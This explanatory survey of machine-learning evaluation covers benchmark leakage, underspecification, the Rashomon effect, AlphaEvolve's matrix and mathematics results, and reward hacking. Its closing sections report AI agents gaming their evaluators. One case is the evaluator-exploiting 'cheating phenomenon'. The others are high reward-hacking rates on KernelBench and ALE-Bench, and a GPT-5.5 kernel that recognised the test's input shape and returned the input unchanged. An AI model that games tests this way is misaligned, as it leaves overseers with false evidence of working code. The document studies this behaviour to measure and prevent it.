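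Held-out data again protect against this. If the bank scores only the winner on 10,000 examples that the search never used, the margin goes back to 1.4 points. The bank has to set those examples aside from the start, which may leave too few for the search when data are scarce.

Public leaderboards need the same protection but can't fully have it. Developers see their TabArena scores before building the next version, so the 51 test datasets gradually become validation data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a model to these datasets or even train on them. They hope to limit this by continually maintaining and updating the benchmark. Researchers connected with TabPFN also help run TabArena. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* reports no sign of anything improper in this, but says an independent referee would be preferable.

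### Choosing a test that matches the use

None of these margins holds under distribution shift, which TabArena can't reveal because it splits its datasets at random. Purucker and colleagues give an example of when a random split is right and when it isn't.

Alice and Bob have the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds worth investigating. Her test transactions come from the same period as her training data, so a random split imitates her task well, and testing only on the latest transactions would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen. A random split would make his model look better than it is, because the model would train on transactions from after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in practice. He should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. The same model could therefore have a different error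 rate for each task, and the table doesn't show which one applies.

A third kind of split keeps groups together. If a hospital wants to use a model trained on other hospitals' data, entire hospitals should be held out of training and used for testing. A random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so the model can do well by learning each hospital's practices.

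BeyondArena, a benchmark that Purucker and colleagues released in June 2026, splits each dataset in the way that fits its original purpose. They examined 1,128 datasets, kept 142, and compared 11 models on them. Three were tabular foundation models, and the other eight were older methods such as gradient boosting and neural networks fitted to each dataset. The foundation models led on small tables with random splits. Overall, they were clearly better on half of the datasets, at least one of them matched the best older method on another 20%, and they clearly lost on 30% (42 datasets).

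The losses were concentrated in data with grouped splits and in tables with more than 100,000 rows. Foundation models also did badly when the test data came from a later period, but size seems to explain most of that, since 57% of the datasets split by time had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. After controlling for size, splitting by group still had a significant effect, but splitting by time did not. Four of the ten researchers work with Prior Labs, which sells foundation models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

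To see the effect of using the wrong test, they also replaced the grouped splits with random ones on two grouped datasets and ranked the models again. The agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Someone who used the random split to choose a model could easily have chosen the wrong one, no matter how many examples the test had.

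Newer networks have reduced the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* reports the highest overall score on BeyondArena among the methods it compared, although tuned neural networks of the older kind stayed ahead on grouped, time-based and large data. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best older methods even with grouped splits. (For some grouped datasets, Prior Labs left in the column that identifies the group, which the benchmark's own procedure removes.)

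In Cheng and colleagues' tables, Kumo-Tabular led BeyondArena by October in predicting both numbers and categories. It beat the best older method by about 220 points for numbers and 200 for categories, less than half its lead on TabArena.

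## Google's study of models that test alike and behave differently

A search like auto-sklearn's usually ends with several models whose scores are almost the same. Which one it returns matters only if they behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 40 researchers mostly at Google, trained the same model many times to test whether models with equal scores do behave differently. The trained models scored about the same on the ordinary test but behaved differently when conditions changed.

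The Google researchers called the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, because nothing in the data or the objective distinguishes them. A misleading correlation in the data can also make a model with a good test score fail in use, but that is a separate problem.

### Ink marks and melanoma

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with a surgical pen. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 moles with and without this ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. They gave all the pictures to a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

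| Pictures | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The likely reason is that ink appeared more often in the training pictures of melanomas. If so, the search worked correctly, since using the ink lowered the error. Researchers call this kind of correlation a shortcut. A test on held-out pictures from the same clinics would not reveal it, and training on more pictures from those clinics would not help, because all of these pictures would have the same correlation.

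### Data that fit two answers equally well

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of cases grows in proportion to exp((β − 1/D) × t), where t is the time in days. The early case counts therefore reveal β − 1/D but not β or D separately. These two invented diseases have the same early growth:

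| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People each early case infects in total, R = βD | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R | 15% | 1.5% |

A program that fits β and D to the first few weeks could return either pair, depending on its starting values, and one forecast would be ten times the other. Both pairs fit the data equally well, unlike in the ink example, where the data favored the wrong answer. One more fact, such as how long patients stay infectious, would settle which pair is right without making the fit any worse.

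### Changing only the random seed

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so nobody can find the equally good solutions by algebra. D'Amour and colleagues looked for them by experiment. They trained copies of a network with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They checked that the copies scored practically the same on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that matters in use but that the ordinary test leaves out.

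If a shortcut in the data were the only cause of a failure, training would favour it in every run, and all the copies should fail to about the same degree. If copies that score the same on the ordinary test get very different results on the stress test, the seed determined that behaviour rather than the data.

For image recognition, the group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, to name the objects in photographs. The stress tests used degraded versions of the photographs. The group repeated the experiment with BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million other images, and changed the seed only in the last stage of training. The table gives average accuracy and, after the ±, the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

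| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

The results of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, add that a copy's result on one kind of image damage may be a poor guide to its result on another.

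Still, the seed accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 lost about 56 percentage points on pixelated photographs, and changing the seed moved the result by only two or three points. The experiment could also miss some underspecification. More robust networks might exist that score just as well on ordinary photographs, but if training never finds them, all the copies will be fragile in the same way.

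The variation was much larger in language. R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had already run a similar experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), with 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The stress test used pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

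A model that answers "yes" whenever two sentences contain the same words would score 0% on those pairs. Matching words is a shortcut, so the two causes can occur together. The training data made the shortcut available, but a network could score just as well while relying on it less, and the seed affected how much each copy relied on it. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the seed affected how much models built on BERT relied on associations between gender and occupation.

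In medical imaging, they tested networks that detect eye disease caused by diabetes on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The seed affected the results more on the new camera than the ordinary test would have suggested. Networks that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied with the seed. (Small groups of patients would show some extra variation anyway, since each changed answer counts for more.)

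The study also tested models that predict acute kidney injury from health records. Such a model can rely on the patient's blood results or on hospital routine, such as the time of day and which tests the staff ordered. How much it relied on each depended on the random seed used in training. When the researchers altered the routine information, two copies trained with different seeds changed their predictions for largely different patients. If a hospital reorganised its laboratory, each copy could therefore make different new errors, even though both had passed the same test.

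### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Copies of a model can also give different predictions for the same person when nothing in the environment has changed. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Breiman was concerned with explanation, because if several models fit equally well but each attributes the outcome to different factors, the fit can't show which explanation is right.

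The Rashomon set is all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best model's error. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of how much these models disagree with the best one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the best model with another model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the best model.

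Suppose two models each decide 1,000 loan applications, and each is 90% accurate, so each makes 100 mistakes. With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they never disagree. If they share 60 mistakes, they disagree on 40 + 40 = 80 applicants. If they share none, they disagree on 200. Marx and colleagues prove the general limit:

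discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + ε

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the second model may make 110 mistakes, and the limit rises to 210 applicants.

Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. If ten such models are each wrong about a separate group of 100 applicants out of 1,000, any two models disagree on 200 applicants, so discrepancy is 20%. But every applicant gets a different answer from one model than from the other nine, so ambiguity is 100%.

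Marx and colleagues measured both on the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled to study predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. They used linear models, which add up weighted features much as Samuel's checkers program did, and an exact solver to search for the models of nearly equal accuracy that disagreed most. One model only 1% less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. The choice among the near-equal models affected the prediction for 44% of people.

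These are worst cases, because the solver was set up to find disagreement and an ordinary developer wouldn't be looking for it. They also show that models can disagree without a complicated network or an imperfect search, since the baseline was the most accurate linear model possible.

Ambiguity can affect some groups more than others, which a single accuracy figure for a dataset does not reveal. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended the measure to models that output probabilities by counting people whose estimated risk could change substantially. For predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% among African Americans, 49% among white people and 98% among Hispanic people.

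### AutoGluon and H2O

AutoML packages train many models in one run, so they produce a sample of the Rashomon set as a by-product. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, September 2026) compares two packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no answers. Each package had two hours for each of four splits of a dataset.

They counted a model as near-equal if its score was within a fixed percentage of the package's best, and tried seven percentages from 1% to 25% with six types of score. Most of their results use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. If the best AUC is 0.850, a 1% tolerance includes models down to about 0.842, and a 15% tolerance includes models down to about 0.72, which few developers would consider equally good.

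AutoGluon and H2O had almost the same average best AUC, at 0.856 and 0.852. A larger share of AutoGluon's models qualified as near-equal, but those models mostly made similar predictions. H2O's near-equal models had higher ambiguity and discrepancy at every tolerance.

To compare explanations, Woźnica and colleagues ranked the features by their importance to each model. They then found the feature that ranked near the top for the largest number of near-equal models, and measured the share of models for which it didn't. A result of 0 means that at least one feature ranks near the top for every model, and 0.6 means that no feature does for more than 40% of them. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's result was close to 0 on most datasets, while H2O's was markedly higher and varied more between datasets.

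AutoGluon's near-equal models disagreed less than H2O's, although they were more varied. They included several gradient boosting programs and several kinds of forest, while H2O's were mostly variants of one gradient boosting program. Woźnica and colleagues suggest that AutoGluon's tree methods settle on similar features, whereas H2O's variants can rank features very differently. Another possible reason is that AutoGluon, in the configuration they used, builds many of its models by averaging copies fitted to different parts of the data, which would make each model steadier.

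The comparison was not entirely even. Memory errors forced the group to limit H2O to 20 models. This probably doesn't explain H2O's higher ambiguity, because if the best model stays the same, adding models to a set can't lower ambiguity. The result for explanations is less certain, because the group calculated feature importance differently for the two packages.

### How much comes from randomness in training

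In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues separated three sources of randomness that a single seed often controls. These are the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They trained 100 networks for each source, varying that source and fixing the other two, and another 100 with all three varying.

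On three datasets in table form, varying only the initial weights produced more disagreement between networks than varying only the order or the dropout, and nearly as much as varying all three. It also led the networks to rely on the least similar features. On images, the three sources had more similar effects, but Apicella and colleagues used a different kind of network there, so they can't tell whether the data or the network caused the difference.

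CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, shows how little accuracy reveals. The networks averaged about 86%, with a standard deviation of less than half a point. Yet for up to about half of the test pictures, at least two near-equal networks gave different answers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, this figure was generally below 20%. (It counts a disagreement between any two of up to 100 networks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 44% for COMPAS.)

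A large Rashomon set did not necessarily mean much disagreement. On the tables, varying the order or the dropout often produced more near-equal networks, but those networks agreed with each other more.

A developer can eliminate this variation by fixing every seed, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary, and a different one might have given an applicant a different answer. Randomness in training selects one of the solutions that the data allow, and the others remain just as well supported after the seed is fixed. The COMPAS result supports this view, because those models disagreed without any randomness in training.

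### Stress tests and added constraints

D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers write down what they require of a model beyond accuracy and build stress tests for each requirement. This partly restores the specification that the search had replaced with an objective. Medical reporting guidelines already include testing on data from other hospitals. Stress tests help against both shortcuts and underspecification, but only when someone has anticipated the problem. Winkler's team had to suspect that the ink mattered before they could test its effect. Stress-test results, like validation scores, also become too optimistic once developers use them to choose among many candidates.

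Once a stress test has found a problem, the developer can add a constraint, such as including blurred pictures in the training data or building in known causes and effects. If the model is underspecified, the constraint need not lower accuracy on the ordinary test, because other solutions score equally well. Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on that test, because a network that ignores ink no longer uses a clue that works on the held-out pictures. The developer then has to accept a lower score or change the test.

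Pretraining on more data is a less targeted remedy. BiT, which was trained this way, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on all the degraded photographs, but when the contrast was changed, accuracy varied more than twice as much between copies of BiT as between copies of ResNet-50.

### Averaging models and reporting disagreement

An ensemble reduces the influence of any one seed, but if all its networks use the same shortcut, the ensemble will too. A small ensemble's decision also depends partly on which models happen to be in it. If 60% of all near-equal models would approve a certain applicant, two models drawn at random will disagree 48% of the time. Two majority votes of five models each will still disagree 43% of the time. With 101 models in each vote, this falls to about 4%.

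Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use ensembles to decide which cases a person should review. Their system sends a case to an expert if the models' vote is close or if their answers change when the input changes slightly. In tests on text and tables, it let through substantially fewer wrong predictions than the same check on a single model, but sent moderately more cases for review. Fairly small ensembles did nearly as well as the full set. Banerjee and colleagues point out that models can all agree on a wrong answer, which no measure of disagreement will catch.

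Developers can also report the disagreement. Marx and colleagues want ambiguity and discrepancy to appear beside the test error, so that people whose result depends on the choice of model can contest that result. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) report disagreement between models' explanations. For each H2O model within 5% of the best, they compute a curve showing how the model's average prediction changes with one feature. They then average the curves and draw a band around the result to show its uncertainty.

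On six of the 35 datasets, only one model qualified. On 15 of the other 29, the band contained less than 70% of the best model's curve. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the band shows the uncertainty of the average, which shrinks as more models are included. On a forest fire dataset with 21 near-equal models, the band contained 14% of the best model's curve, but a typical model could also fall outside such a narrow band. With only two models, the band stretches from one curve to the other, so it contains the best model's curve almost automatically.

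### Choosing a fairer or simpler model

Developers can also choose among many equally accurate models. Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants come from two groups of 500. One model makes 80 of its 100 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, so the error rates are 16% and 4%. Another makes 50 in each, so both rates are 10%. Both models are 90% accurate overall, so developers can choose the second without losing overall accuracy. D'Amour and Heller note that models with equal held-out scores do differ in this way.

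Apicella and colleagues cite work by Lesia Semenova and others showing that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models with competitive accuracy. Noisy data tend to make the set larger. In such cases, a developer might replace a network too complex to follow with a short list of rules that a person can check.

Choosing the fairer model can still reduce accuracy, since a tolerance of one percentage point allows up to ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The fairness measurement also has a margin of error, which is wide for small groups. With 100 held-out people in a group, Hoeffding's margin is about 14 percentage points for one model, and wider for the best of many models. If relying on an unfair correlation improves accuracy on the data, as relying on the ink probably did, the fairer model will score worse on the ordinary test.

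A lender could also use this freedom dishonestly. If its model relies heavily on postcodes, it could search for an equally accurate one that appears to rely on income, and publish only that model's explanation. Woźnica and colleagues call this x-hacking, a term from a 2024 paper by Rahul Sharma and colleagues, who demonstrated it with auto-sklearn.

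## AlphaEvolve and the search for algorithms that can be checked

The networks in Google's study could behave differently in use because the ordinary test left part of their behaviour undetermined. For some problems, a test can cover every possible input, so a search that uses it can return a result as certain as a theorem, even though nobody can predict the result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to edit a program repeatedly and an automatic test to score each version. It has produced several results with this certainty, along with others that were tested only on samples.

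Google DeepMind had already built more specialised systems. AlphaDev (2023) learned to write short routines in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, and found a way to sort three numbers with one instruction fewer than the existing routine. If a sorting routine only compares and moves numbers, its behaviour depends only on their order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so 13 tests can prove such a routine correct. FunSearch (2023) used a language model to evolve a single Python function, and found new solutions to a problem about arranging points so that no three lie on a line. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch worked on 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of suggestions from its language model, while AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines and needs only thousands.

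### How the search works

A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be very poor. The user can also add advice or relevant papers. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
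2. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
3. The software applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can start with small, easy tests and drop programs that do badly, which saves time because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.
4. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

In the 2025 version, the fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many of the suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The database keeps varied programs as well as the top scorers, so that the search doesn't refine only one idea. The edits make sense far more often than the random bit flips in Thompson's genetic algorithm, because they come from models trained on a great deal of code.

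Novikov and colleagues tested this design by removing one part at a time. On a matrix problem, the results got worse when every edit started from the same initial program, when the prompt contained no background, and when only a small language model wrote the edits.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find an entry of the product of two matrices A and B, take a row of A and a column of B, multiply their matching entries and add the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top right entry of the product is

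c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

where a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

| Product | Formula |
|---|---|
| p₁ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) |
| p₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ |
| p₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ |
| p₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) |
| p₆ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) |
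| p₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) |

The four entries are then c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆, c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂, c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆ and c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃. For example, p₁ + p₂ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct value of c₁₂.

Strassen's method never relies on ab being equal to ba, so the entries can themselves be matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

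AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in 56 years for matrices of complex numbers, which have the form x + y√−1. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but they don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Whether AlphaEvolve was first is less certain than the result itself, because later papers by Dumas and colleagues note that someone had already announced a similar result.

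Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more when the method is applied repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices involves five levels of 4×4 blocks, which requires 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁵, or about 255 million, with the new one.

AlphaEvolve edited a program that uses gradient descent to search for matrix multiplication methods, rather than editing the methods directly. It started from a standard version of that program. The evaluator ran each edited program on several matrix sizes with several random seeds, and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Over 15 successful rounds of editing, the language models added random noise to the search and a penalty that pulled the numbers in the formulas towards whole numbers and halves. The resulting programs found methods that improved on the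 best known ones for 14 matrix sizes.

### Checking the formula for every matrix

Every method of this type is a list of products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Expanding the products turns each entry of the answer into a weighted sum of terms such as a₁₂b₂₁.

For 4×4 matrices, A, B and the answer each have 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. The method is correct for all matrices exactly when the 64 coefficients from the ordinary formula are 1 and the other 4,032 are 0. Each coefficient is a sum of 48 terms made from known weights, so a computer can check them all in a moment.

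Gradient descent produces weights such as 0.4998, which would give only approximately correct answers. The evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest whole number or half before checking the formula, and rejected any formula that was incorrect after rounding.

Checking the formula does not require understanding the language models, the program they wrote or the path that gradient descent took. The result would be just as certain if someone had guessed the formula. Hoare wanted this kind of guarantee for written programs.

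This guarantee applies only to exact arithmetic, however. The kind of rounding that changed the texts in He's experiment can also make a matrix product wrong. If a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 0.1 and b₂₂ = 10²⁰, Strassen's method computes c₁₂ as (0.1 − 10²⁰) + 10²⁰, which comes out as 0 instead of 0.1. A method can therefore pass the algebraic check and still be unsuitable for some calculations.

### Later matrix results

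The original 48-multiplication formula uses complex weights. It also works on real matrices but saves nothing there, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this limitation in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Replacing A with AV and B with V⁻¹B, where V is an invertible matrix, leaves the product unchanged, since (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB. Changes like this turn one correct method into another with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found one that made all the weights ordinary fractions, and they listed all 48 products so that anyone can check them.

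*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), by the same three researchers, describes a later version with a better bound on rounding error. By their measure, each level of 4×4 blocks multiplies the main factor in the bound by about 25, compared with 38 for their earlier version. The new version needs about 20% more operations in total.

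A program that uses fewer multiplications can still be slower. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, mostly additions and subtractions. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications but only 48 additions, so the ordinary method is better for 4×4 matrices of single numbers. The new method helps when the entries are large blocks. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 blocks in the ordinary way takes about two billion operations, while adding them takes one million, so avoiding 16 multiplications saves far more work than the 156 extra operations add.

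Searches without language models have also advanced. A flip graph connects correct methods that differ by a small change. For example, if two products share a factor a, then

abc + ab′c′ = a(b + b′)c + ab′(c′ − c)

where c and c′ record which entries of the answer each product contributes to. Replacing the left side with the right gives a different method that is still correct. The search makes many such changes until two products can merge into one. It never has to reject a wrong method, because every step preserves correctness. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports improvements to 79 methods found this way, and *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), which also moves between different sizes of matrix, reports improvements for 207 sizes.

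### Results in use at Google

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of Google's computing systems. In the table, a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a specialised chip.

| Task | Result | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing machines for jobs in data centres | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Simulation on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measurements after deployment |
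| Dividing up matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini | Kernel 23% faster on average, Gemini's training time 1% shorter | Timing on real chips, with half of the matrix shapes held out |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Removes unnecessary bits | Verification that the circuit still worked correctly, and review by its designers |
| Speeding up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Random inputs during the search, then confirmation by experts that the code was correct for all inputs |

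The data-centre result is a formula short enough to work through by hand. When a job arrives, let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The scheduler prefers machines with a high value of

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 16 processors and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.125, m is 0.8 and the score is about −7.5. The job goes to the first machine. Placing it on the second would have left 14 processors with only 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination few jobs could use.

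The formula only ranks machines that Google's existing scheduler has already found able to run the job. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it can't send a job to a machine that is too small. The 0.7% saving is an average over the workloads Google measured, and could shrink if those workloads changed. The kernel for training Gemini is similar, since the search could change how the work was divided but not the mathematical operation. Like a learned index, both have written rules that protect correctness, while their performance depends on the data.

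Google chose this formula over a neural network trained for the same task partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Other design software later found the same chip simplification independently, so that result was more modest than it may sound.

Google has used AlphaEvolve more widely since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut the extra data written by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%. In two days, it also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken months. In DNA sequencing, it reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The announcement gives much less detail about how Google checked these results. An update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026.

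### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

AlphaEvolve suits mathematical problems that ask for an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, because a program can often check the object completely. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. A program can check this by measuring each sphere's distance from the centre and the distances between all 175,528 pairs. This check proves that 593 spheres can fit but doesn't rule out a larger number.

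Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one problem, a cheap language model beat the best published result for a few dollars.

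The search exploited gaps in some evaluators, a behavior Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that evaluators checked a condition, such as "this function is never negative", at only a finite number of points. For example, an evaluator that checks a function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would accept −sin²(10πx), which is exactly 0 at those points but negative everywhere between them.

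A stricter evaluator can close this gap without checking infinitely many points. If the function's slope is always between −2 and 2, its value can fall by at most 0.1 within 0.05 of a test point. A function whose value is at least 0.1 at every test point is therefore never negative.

Other problems ask for a construction that works for infinitely many sizes. One concerns a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a program that builds such a set for any p, and scored it on many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one resulting construction gives a set of at most

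p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points.

The evaluator could test the construction on only a finite number of primes, so it could not show that the construction works for all primes. Google's Deep Think, a language model built for long reasoning, therefore wrote a proof. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four dimensions, the proof used mathematics too advanced for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

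People influenced these results considerably. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the researchers told it that a certain size was possible, without saying how to reach it. They also found that experts in a problem always got better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator may take only a few hours to write, but finding the invalid solutions it accepts can take much longer.

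### When the score improves and the task does not

Most software has no equivalent of the 4,096 coefficients, so its evaluators have to use samples. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers at Weco AI tried to find out how often this happens when agents optimise code. *SpecBench*, a later study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), includes this work as an appendix.

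In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents tried to speed up kernels for graphics processors, the chips that train most neural networks. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was how fast a complete model trained with that kernel. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agents improved programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

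Zhao and colleagues paired three language models with five versions of the agent and ran each combination three times, with 100 steps per run. They counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking.

Longer searches made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This resembles the neural network whose validation score kept rising after its test results started to fall.

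These percentages are better evidence of how often a visible gain fails to carry over than of how often agents cheat, because they include more than deliberate cheating. They would include an agent that makes a kernel faster by switching off calculations that training needs, so that the complete model fails. They would also include an agent that writes a legitimately faster kernel, if that kernel takes up so little of the training time that the gain doesn't show in the measurement. On ALE-Bench, a program that happens to suit the visible cases better than the rest also counts, and the results for individual models varied widely between runs.

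Asking the agents to review their own work for reward hacking gave inconsistent results. When they did this after each improvement, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a clear case of a model deliberately exploiting a test. The task was to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test used about 1.6 billion random numbers, all between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether its input had the same dimensions as the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel was 374 times as fast as the original and gave the right answer for every number in the test, but it would have failed if the test had included even one negative number.

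### Hidden tests for larger programs

SpecBench applies the same idea to 30 larger programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. Agents get a written description and tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests combine those features in ways the description requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test checks both in one query.

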